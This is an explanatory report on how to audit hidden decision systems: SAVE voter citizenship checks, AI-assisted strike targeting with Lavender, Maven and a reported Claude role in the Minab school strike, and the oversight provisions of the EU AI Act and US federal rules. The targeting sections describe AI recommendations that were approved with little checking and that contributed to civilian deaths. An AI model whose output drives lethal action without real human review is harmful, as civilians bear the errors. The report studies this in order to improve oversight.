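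The figure is not a lower bound for the whole country, because the researchers did not choose the four jurisdictions at random. It may also overstate SAVE's current error rate. If Texas had had the passport data from the start, SAVE would presumably not have flagged those 506 people, and the known errors would have been 72 out of 2,218, or about 3 percent. That is also a lower bound, for the same reason as the original figure.

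None of these figures measures how many noncitizens SAVE misses. A random sample of voters it did not flag would be little help because so few noncitizens register. Utah checked more than 2 million records in April 2026 and found 27 noncitizens and another 25 likely ones. At that rate, an auditor would need to check more than 100,000 voters to have a good chance of finding one.

USCIS could learn more from planted cases, like those used in covert tests of airport screening. It knows who became a citizen last month and who holds a green card. It could run a random sample of each group through SAVE using only the details that states submit, without needing anyone to answer a letter. It could then count how many new citizens SAVE wrongly flags as noncitizens and how many green card holders it fails to flag.

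### A first screen or the final decision

The Bipartisan Policy Center concluded that SAVE "performs poorly" as the sole test of citizenship but is valuable as a first screen. A search that narrows 18 million voters to 2,724 is useful even if a fifth or more of the flags are wrong, because officials can examine each flagged case.

SAVE can also be more accurate than the methods states used before. In 2019 Texas abandoned an attempt to find noncitizens with its own data after it wrongly flagged thousands of citizens. In Iowa, the secretary of state had ordered local officials to challenge the ballots of 2,176 people in the 2024 election. According to Raw Story's *Iowa claims to find hundreds of noncitizens on voter rolls*, his office later checked them in SAVE and confirmed only 277 as noncitizens, which in effect cleared the other 87 percent.

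Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division that runs SAVE, argues that the agency only supplies information and that states decide what to do with it. Texas officials say they have a duty to keep noncitizens off the rolls, and SAVE did find some. In Denton County, though, the 14 confirmed noncitizens had said on the registration form that they were not citizens, and staff had registered them anyway. The county could have found them by searching its own forms.

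State election chiefs who oppose the expansion of SAVE argued in a joint comment that noncitizen voting is too rare to justify the risk to eligible voters (Secretaries of State, 2025). The size of that risk depends mostly on what a state does after SAVE flags a voter. If the state first checks its own files and repeats the search with the latest data, far fewer citizens will receive a letter about their status. If it also doesn't treat a missing reply as proof that someone is not a citizen, citizens who miss the letter will stay registered.

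A state could also estimate how many of the silent voters are citizens. For example, Texas could draw 200 at random from its 2,000 or so unresolved cases and have investigators search naturalization and birth records for each. The estimate would have a margin of error of at most about 7 percentage points.

### The lawsuits over SAVE

The League of Women Voters and other plaintiffs sued over the expansion in 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Judge Sparkle Sooknanan was sympathetic but declined in November to halt it at that early stage, because the plaintiffs could not name a single naturalized citizen whose registration SAVE's errors had affected. Texas had announced its flags only four weeks earlier, so few if any of the 30-day deadlines had passed, and most of the affected voters could not yet have known about the errors.

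In June 2026 a federal judge blocked the expansion, ruling that it violated privacy and voting rights. The government paused some of SAVE's new features, but another judge ordered it to restore access for Florida, Ohio, Iowa and Indiana because of an earlier settlement. Neither ruling stopped states from pursuing people SAVE had already flagged.

On September 25 the Supreme Court allowed the expanded searches to resume. The majority held that blocking them would cause the government irreparable harm by preventing it from helping states run the midterm elections. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by the other liberal justices, answered that burdening or disenfranchising even a few lawful voters would be worse. Both sides expected little effect on the November vote because the 90-day ban on systematic removals had already begun. States could still remove voters one at a time, and the scope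 of the ban is before the Court in another case.

A separate lawsuit, filed in March 2026, accuses Texas of discriminating against naturalized citizens by acting on outdated data. The court had not ruled on it by late September.

*Federal judge questions DOJ voter 'purge' targeting minorities right before election* (Hutzler, 2026) reports that in October, voting rights groups asked a judge to stop the Justice Department from sending states its lists of alleged noncitizens. Talking Points Memo's *Judge Forces DOJ Lawyer to Admit That 'Noncitizen' Lists Have 'High Error Rate'* reports that a department lawyer, Kenneth Kao, conceded in court that it was a "fair statement" to say such lists had a high error rate. He could not have calculated an exact rate from the states' records, because they do not show how many of the people who never replied are citizens.

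## Air strikes planned with AI

People killed in an air strike cannot contest the decision to target them, whereas voters whom SAVE wrongly flags can at least show a passport. The military that carried out the strike holds the intelligence, the video and the record of where its bombs fell. Survivors may know exactly who died but not why their building was targeted.

The most careful field study of such errors examined strikes in Iraq, where people chose the targets. Reporting from Gaza and Iran covers militaries that used AI to help choose targets.

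### Visiting the bomb sites in Iraq

In 2014 a US-led coalition began bombing the Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria. By 2017 it had acknowledged that 89 of its more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq, about one in 157, had killed civilians. In *The Uncounted*, Khan and Gopal (2017) compared that rate with what they found on the ground.

The two journalists picked three areas that ISIS had held: the town centers of Shura and Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded neighborhood of Mosul. They visited all 103 sites in those areas that aircraft had struck under ISIS rule, so they also covered strikes that nobody had reported. They interviewed witnesses, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of ISIS, and studied satellite images from before and after the strikes. They went door to door to find out where ISIS members had lived, and checked every allegation with local administrators, security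 forces or health officials.

The Iraqi air force had bombed the same areas, so the journalists still had to establish whose strikes these were. They gave the coordinates to US Air Force analysts, who compared them with the coalition's strike log:

| Distance to a strike in the log | Sites | Strikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 meters | 30 | 6 (20%) | At least 21 |
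| Up to 600 meters | 65 | 15 (23%) | At least 54 |

On either definition, about one in five strikes had killed a civilian, 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. In about half of the deadly strikes, the journalists could find no ISIS target nearby.

They chose the three areas by judgment, so one in five is not an estimate for the whole air war. All three were built-up, and strikes on open country would presumably kill fewer civilians. But the study also left out western Mosul, which may have had the most civilian deaths, and every strike after December 2016, when more commanders gained the power to call them in. The gap between one in five and the official rate is too wide for chance to explain. If the 30 closest matches had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, and even the low end of that range, 6 percent, is nine times the official rate.

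### Why the coalition's own reviews missed the deaths

The coalition reviewed a strike for civilian deaths if its crews noticed something wrong or an outsider reported it. Staff checked the log for the strike and then examined video and other records, but did not routinely send anyone to the site. They rejected most outside reports, usually because the log showed no strike at that time and place.

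The log was incomplete, however. The nearest strike it listed was 600 meters from Qaiyara's water plant, although the coalition had published a video of a direct hit on the plant. A spokesman explained a similar discrepancy at the town's bridge by saying that the log included only one of several strikes made within an hour. Even an auditor who sampled the log at random would have missed the strikes it left out.

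Basim Razzo, a businessman in Mosul, lost his wife, daughter, brother and nephew in September 2015 when the coalition bombed two family homes it had mistaken for an ISIS headquarters. A drone had filmed the houses for 95 minutes and recorded no weapons. The coalition's analysts considered men opening a gate consistent with a headquarters, and noted that they saw no women or children outside. Women rarely went out under ISIS, and the drone did most of its filming in the afternoon heat. The analysts counted a lack of evidence against people who did not know they were under suspicion, as a non-response rule does.

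Razzo took a nine-page file to the US embassy in February 2016. A military lawyer replied that there was no way to prove US involvement, though more than three months earlier an internal review had found the report credible. The coalition blamed "an administrative oversight" for leaving the deaths out of its public count. It later offered Razzo $15,000, which he refused.

Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, a former commander of the coalition, had argued that outside critics relied on scant information from questionable sources and could not match the military's own assessments. This objection is fair for counts compiled from a distance, but weaker for a study based on site visits. The air commander, Jeffrey Harrigian, told the journalists that finding the truth would take both the view from the air and interviews on the ground. *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), by Airwars, a London nonprofit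 that tracks civilian deaths, reports that the coalition had not responded publicly three weeks after the study was published.

Khan later obtained about 1,300 of the military's internal assessments through freedom of information requests. According to Utrecht University, the main causes she found were flawed intelligence, confirmation bias and misidentified targets. The files are good evidence of why strikes went wrong, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate, because the military opened a file only after someone noticed or reported a possible problem.

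### What sources said about Lavender

In April 2024, *+972 Magazine*, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, reported that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza for assassination. According to The Conversation, the report relied on six unnamed sources in Israeli intelligence.

According to those sources, Lavender learned to recognize members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from photos, phone data and social connections. Fortune (2024) reports that it scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, and that its list of potential targets reached as many as 37,000 people. The training data also included some civil defense workers, so the system could have learned to mark people who resembled them.

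About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They judged the selections correct about 90 percent of the time, and the army then approved sweeping use of Lavender, according to the part of the article reposted on iSideWith. After that, officers typically spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorizing a strike, and checked only that the target was male (Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza*).

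The Israeli military disputes this. In a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of terrorist organizations. It also rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people. The same software can be both a database and a scoring system, so the important disagreement is over how much an officer checked before each strike. An outsider would need the approval records to settle that, and the military holds them.

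### How a sample can authorize errors

If the sources are right, the army used a proper method for measuring errors. When 10 percent of a random sample of 400 people are wrongly marked, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. For a list of 37,000, that range is roughly 2,600 to 4,800 people.

The check could identify only the 40 or so errors in the sample. Finding the others would have required reviewing the rest of the list, but the army reportedly reduced those reviews in response to the result. The short check that remained would have caught few of them, because it looked at whether the target was male, and men wrongly marked as militants would pass. The sample therefore established how many errors the army was prepared to accept, but almost all of them stayed on the list.

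US states also publish error rates from random samples of unemployment claims and keep running their programs. But they normally correct the wrong decisions they find, and other claimants can appeal. People on Lavender's list could not appeal, and a later review cannot reverse a killing.

Using the software could be justified if human analysts make mistakes in more than one case in ten, but someone would first have to check a random sample of human-chosen targets in the same way. Even then, a higher human error rate would not justify dropping the individual checks. Reviewing 37,000 people takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each. At an hour each, 100 analysts working full time would need about nine weeks. That is slow in a war, but they could begin with the people the army planned to strike first.

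The 90 percent figure also measured only whether someone was affiliated with Hamas, not whether that person was a lawful target, whether they were at home, or how many relatives were with them. If the intelligence staff judged the sample using the same faulty records as the software, they would have counted some wrong matches as correct. If the army later lowered the score needed to enter the list, the figure would no longer have applied.

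### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026) has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. The school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, within the same outer wall.

The evidence that a US missile hit the school is strong. Bellingcat and The New York Times each found evidence of a Tomahawk strike on the compound (Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school*), and neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the building was the intended point of impact, which would rule out a missile that was aimed at the base and missed (AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). The White House and the State Department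 rejected the mission's report.

The US military's use of the Maven Smart System is also well documented. Maven is Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps identify targets. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Its part in choosing the school is less certain. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

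Accounts also differ on the role of Claude, an Anthropic language model that worked with Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while a New York Times article carried by the Oman Observer says that Claude does not directly create targets.

As of November 26, the Pentagon had not published its findings. An official told KEYT that investigators submitted them in April to Central Command, which runs US operations in the region. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) recounts Bloomberg's October report that senior officials intended to hold the findings until after the November 3 midterm elections. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility for a 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul less than a month after it happened.

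### Three explanations for the strike

Most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials. A US official told AP (2026) that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as 2019, but that the people developing targets did not know. Bloomberg's sources also blamed old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

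| Explanation | What officials reportedly described | A record that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated intelligence | The military still believed the building was part of a naval base | The date when someone last checked the target against new images |
| Ignored warnings | The analyst's finding did not spread between agencies | A list of who received and opened it |
| Over-reliance on AI | Staff used AI for work that had taken analysts hours | Maven's log, and the time people spent checking its recommendation |

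All three may be true. Maven could have recommended a building from an old file, and officers could have approved it because nobody had passed on the correction. In that case, it may be wrong to say the officers ignored the warning, because it never reached them.

O'Connor reports that, according to former officials, the AI systems used in the war largely worked as programmed. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision. Neither statement rules out over-reliance on AI, because software can work as programmed on bad data and a person can approve its output without checking it.

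Bad intelligence also led the coalition to bomb Razzo's home, so the school's destruction does not by itself show that AI made such errors more likely. To measure that, investigators would have to compare the error rate for targets Maven recommended with the rate for targets people chose from the same files. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up errors caused by false assumptions, and that a military cannot tell whether its tools help if it does not assess its strikes afterwards.

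A simple search before the war might have caught this mistake. The military could have compared every planned target with public maps of schools and hospitals, then had a person look at each match.

### Cuts to the civilian harm office

Congress ordered the creation of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in late 2022, and one of its tasks was to update the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and places of worship. Pete Hegseth, who became defense secretary in 2025, slashed the center's size, and the updates stopped. AP attributes this account to Wes Bryant, who had led the center's work on harm assessments. NPR's report, carried by WYSU (2026), also describes the center as "dramatically scaled back."

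Hegseth has argued that "stupid rules of engagement" get in the way of winning. One former Pentagon official told AP that the strike on the school was a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

The cuts probably made such mistakes more likely, but they cannot fully explain them. Bryant said the no-strike list was already known to be out of date when he worked there, and the analyst's finding had been lost years before. The office might have corrected the entry for Minab if it had kept its staff, but nobody has shown that the school was due to be reviewed next.

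### What outsiders can and cannot see

AP found from satellite images that the attack had hit at least five buildings in the compound and that a fence separated the school from the base, but it could not establish how many missiles struck the school. Video helped identify the attacker only because few militaries have Tomahawk missiles. In Iraq, where two air forces were bombing the same towns, the journalists needed the coalition's log to identify who had carried out a strike.

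Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war and kept most foreign reporters out, and families feared punishment for speaking. Amnesty International (2026) could not talk directly to witnesses or victims' families, so it interviewed three people outside the country instead. Sky later reported from Minab that 73 of the students killed were boys and 47 were girls, though earlier news reports had widely described a girls' school.

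Counting by name guards against false claims from either government. Airwars adds a name supplied by an official to its minimum count only if it finds an independent source. Within days of the strike, Iranian state media put the toll at 168. In April a local prosecutor lowered it to 156, close to Airwars' figure. But counting this way took months for a single strike. Official Iranian figures cited by Amnesty International list at least 2,362 civilian deaths by April 7, about 7 percent of them at the school. Deaths in other strikes will often get less attention, so the named cases cannot show what share of strikes went wrong.

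Outsiders can recognize some errors, such as a strike on a classroom of six-year-olds, but other errors look the same as successes. If software marks a man as a militant and a bomb kills him at home, a satellite image shows the same ruined house whether or not the software was right. His neighbors may insist that he was a civilian, but they might not have known if he was a fighter, so testing their claim requires the intelligence file.

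Measuring the error rate in Iran would take the combination Harrigian described. The United States had struck about 13,000 targets after a month. Investigators could visit a random sample of 400 and compare each site with its target file. If a fifth of the sampled strikes had killed civilians, as in the Iraqi towns, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. Investigators would also need to check that every destroyed building they found in satellite images appeared in the strike log. The United States would have to release the log and the files, and Iran would have to let investigators in and allow families to speak without fear of arrest.

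## What the EU AI Act and US federal rules require for hidden systems

The EU's AI Act excludes military AI, so it would not cover a targeting system like Lavender even if an EU army used it. It covers many civilian systems that people cannot see, such as AI that scores welfare claims or travelers. In the United States, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office sets rules for federal agencies' civilian AI. The Act and the memorandum both require some checks that do not depend on a complaint, but neither requires anyone to review a random sample of decisions.

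### Which systems fall outside the AI Act

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes," whether a ministry or a private contractor runs it. This exclusion is in Article 2(3) of the original law, which AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) reproduces.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If immigration officers and an intelligence service both use a border risk score, the Act still covers the officers' use. But the agency is the first to decide how to describe its system, and people who don't know the system exist can't dispute that description.

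Simple software can also fall outside the Act, which defines AI as a system that "infers" how to produce its output. The Act's introductory notes exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. Michigan's MiDAS applied fixed rules, so a similar system in Europe would probably not count as AI, even if it wrongly accused many people.

### What applies in December 2026

Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including helping decide who gets public benefits and assessing the risk a traveler poses. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and others on the deployer, which uses it.

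The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed several of these duties in July 2026. The dates below are for Annex III systems:

| Article | Duty or right | Does it depend on the affected person acting? | Formal start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26(11) | Deployers tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system | No | December 2, 2027 |
| 27 | Public bodies and some companies assess risks to people's rights before using a system | No | December 2, 2027 |
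| 49 | Providers and public deployers register the system | No | August 2, 2026 |
| 72 | Providers monitor the system after selling it | No | August 2, 2026 |
| 73 | Providers report serious incidents | No, but somebody has to notice the incident | August 2, 2026 |
| 77 | Authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents | No | August 2, 2026 |
| 86 | People can obtain an explanation of a decision | Yes | August 2, 2026 |

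Articles 49, 72, 73 and 86 of the EU AI Act, which cover "high-risk" systems, apply from August 2026. But the section that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027, so an agency can argue that it has nothing to register or explain yet.

The high-risk rules do not apply to a system that enters service before December 2027 unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design does not change, but the law sets no such deadline for private companies. AI in the EU's large shared border databases must comply by the end of 2030.

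For now, people who suspect an error have to rely mostly on older laws. Data protection law lets them ask an organization for the data it holds on them. That law also gave the Dutch data protection authority the power to investigate the childcare model.

### A border risk score under the Act

Samira, an invented traveler, visits her sister in an EU country every summer. In 2028 the country's immigration agency begins using a new AI system that scores arriving travelers on their risk of overstaying. The system treats a missing exit record as an overstay. Samira left by ferry the year before, and the port never uploaded its records. She gets a high score, and an officer questions her for an hour before letting her in. She assumes the agency picked her at random.

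The agency's own staff have the first chance to find the fault. Article 27 requires them to describe who is likely to be affected and what harm the system could do. Someone who knows the ferry ports might think of the missing records. But they do this assessment before the agency uses the system, and it does not have to include an error rate. The 2026 amendments let the agency reuse parts of its data protection assessment, which saves work but could repeat any oversight in it.

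The agency must also tell Samira that she is subject to a high-risk system. The official wording, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, does not specify how, so a sentence on an entry form might be enough. That sentence would tell her that the system exists but not that it had flagged her. If police used the score to look for criminals, a separate EU directive would apply, which lets countries delay or omit information that could obstruct an investigation.

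According to the European Commission's *Article 49*, systems for policing, migration and border control go into a non-public section of the EU register. Only the Commission and certain national authorities can see that section, so the people affected cannot look the systems up there. Even in this section, agencies using these systems do not have to include the summary of their Article 27 assessment that other public bodies must provide.

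If the agency refused Samira entry, she could ask why. *Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. If the explanation mentioned an overstay, she could show her ferry ticket. But the right covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and being questioned for an hour might not qualify. EU or national law can also restrict the right.

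The company that built the system could find the fault without hearing from her. CMS, a law firm, explains that Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The company could search for travelers with two recorded entries and no exit between them. These travelers must have left before they entered again, so an exit record is missing in each case.

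The company needs the agency's data to do this. If the deployer is a law enforcement authority, its "sensitive operational data" is exempt from the monitoring duty. Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months, or longer if another law or the system's purpose requires it. If Samira complained a year later, the record of her first score might be gone.

Once the company learns of the fault, it may have to report it. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If the missing records mostly affected one nationality, for example, the scores might amount to unlawful discrimination. Someone would have to notice this pattern before the provider could report it. The provider would then normally have 15 days to notify the national authority that enforces the Act. That authority must take appropriate measures within seven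 days of the report, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73*.

An equality body could also investigate. Under the amended Article 77, it can obtain documents through the authority that enforces the Act, which for border systems is usually the data protection authority. If the documents don't show whether the system breaches people's rights, the equality body can ask for technical tests. Testers could then submit records for invented travelers that are identical except that some lack an exit record. This is the Act's most promising way to find errors that nobody has complained about, but the equality body still needs a reason to investigate this system and enough staff to do it.

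### No duty to take a random sample

None of these provisions requires anyone to check randomly chosen decisions. Article 72 requires monitoring but does not specify the method. A provider could comply by studying complaints and technical faults, and so miss travelers like Samira.

Suppose the agency questions 20,000 travelers a year, 1,500 of them because of missing exit records. A random sample of 400 would include about 30 such cases, enough to estimate their share at 7.5 percent, give or take 2.6 percentage points. Reviewers would have to check ferry tickets or passenger lists, because the agency's own file would appear to confirm the overstay.

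The Commission could still recommend this in its guidance on monitoring plans, which must include a template and is due by September 2, 2027. The original Act called for a binding template, but the 2026 amendments made it voluntary so that providers could fit their monitoring to their own organizations. That flexibility is useful for a small company, but it also lets a provider choose a method that finds few errors.

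The amendments let deployers process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. This removes one obstacle to measuring bias, because agencies often lack such data, as the UK's benefits department did when it tested its advances model. But the new provision explicitly does not require deployers to look for bias.

By contrast, US states must sample their unemployment decisions every week, and H.R. 4971 would require random audits of the terrorist watchlist.

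### The US memorandum on high-impact AI

The White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put minimum practices in place for these systems, and must stop using any system that does not comply.

Several of the practices don't depend on anyone complaining. Agencies must test a system before using it, assess its likely impact, train its operators and monitor its performance. Monitoring includes periodic human review where feasible. As in the EU, the agency can choose which cases to review, so it could review only those the system flagged.

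Agencies must also give people a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, but this helps only those who know about the decision. Under the memorandum's 2024 predecessor, agencies had to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them. M-25-21's minimum practices do not include this, so a US version of Samira could appeal a decision but would have no right to be told about it.

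An agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice by explaining in writing why following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office, review it every year and publish a summary. Outsiders can see that an agency has skipped a safeguard, which makes the waiver less worrying than an exemption that nobody has to record.

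Most agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI systems. In December 2024, under the earlier memorandum, agencies listed more than 1,700 uses, 227 of which they considered likely to affect rights or safety. The Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory includes Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to identify people by their faces. The department listed the app as high-impact and already in use. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, one of the two agencies using it, reported that it was still developing its monitoring procedures and had not completed an impact assessment.

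The April 2026 deadline had not passed, so the entry alone does not show a breach. It gave journalists and members of Congress something specific to ask about. But the inventory does not show how often the app identifies the wrong person, and anyone it misidentified would not find their own case there.

### AI for national security in the United States

M-25-21 does not apply to AI that is part of a national security system, such as a military command or intelligence system. It therefore does not govern the use of Maven to plan air strikes. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are also exempt from the public inventory.

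In October 2024, under President Joe Biden, the White House issued separate rules for these systems that banned some uses and required agencies to assess, test and monitor high-impact ones. High-impact uses included using AI to classify someone as a known or suspected terrorist when this could affect their liberty, immigration status or ability to enter the country. Agencies had to list their high-impact systems every year, but the list went to the president's national security adviser and not to the public. Because the rules rest on a presidential memorandum, a president can rewrite or withdraw them without Congress.

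The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It concerns weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Software that recommends a target for an officer to approve falls outside that definition, even if the officer spends only 20 seconds on the decision.

None of these rules gives a person harmed by an error in a national security system a way to find out about it. Inspectors general and congressional committees can ask for the records, but they have to know what to ask for.

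### Staff who report hidden failures

Employees may be the only people who know about an error in a secret system. Sandra Palmen correctly identified the injustice in a memo on the Dutch childcare cases, but the memo remained unpublished for more than three years.

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects public- and private-sector employees from retaliation if they had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. They can report to their employer or directly to an authority, and the Commission opened an online channel for AI reports in November 2025. The directive protects employees who go public only in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have not acted in time or the danger is imminent.

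The postponement also weakens this protection. Until December 2027, an agency that fails to tell travelers about a risk score does not breach Article 26, so an employee cannot report it as such a breach. An employee could still report a violation of data protection law, which the directive also covers. But the directive leaves national rules on classified information intact, so it offers little protection to an intelligence analyst who finds an error in a secret list.

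California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose jobs involve managing the risk of serious safety incidents at companies that develop the most powerful AI models. They can report a violation of the law or a danger from a "catastrophic risk," meaning one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

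Few failures in benefit systems or watchlists would qualify. Thousands of false fraud accusations spread over two years are not a single incident, and most of the agencies and contractors that run such systems do not develop frontier models. California's general whistleblower law is more useful here because it protects employees in any industry who report suspected legal violations. An employee who finds a high error rate that breaks no law has less protection.

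### Arguments over the exemptions

The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, so the EU had limited room to regulate it. The practical argument for secrecy is that smugglers could learn from a public entry which crossings use a border system, and that police would be reckless to send details of a live investigation to a software company.

These are good reasons to keep some information from the public and from providers, but not from an independent reviewer with clearance. The data protection authority can already see entries in the non-public register that travelers cannot. A government could apply the same approach to national security AI by giving a national oversight body a complete list of systems and the power to sample their decisions.

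The Act's exemption for sensitive operational data is also narrow, covering only data on police work whose disclosure could jeopardize criminal proceedings. Disclosing the number of wrong flags in a sample of 400 would rarely do that, so a police force could usually give the provider its error rate while withholding the case files.

The delay until December 2027 has a different justification. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the bodies writing the technical standards for high-risk systems missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard only in October 2026. Without standards, providers would have to guess what the law requires and might spend money on the wrong tests.

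This argument is stronger for some duties than for others. A company may need a standard to decide how accurate a risk score should be, but an agency does not need one to tell travelers that it uses the score or to start reviewing a random sample of its decisions.
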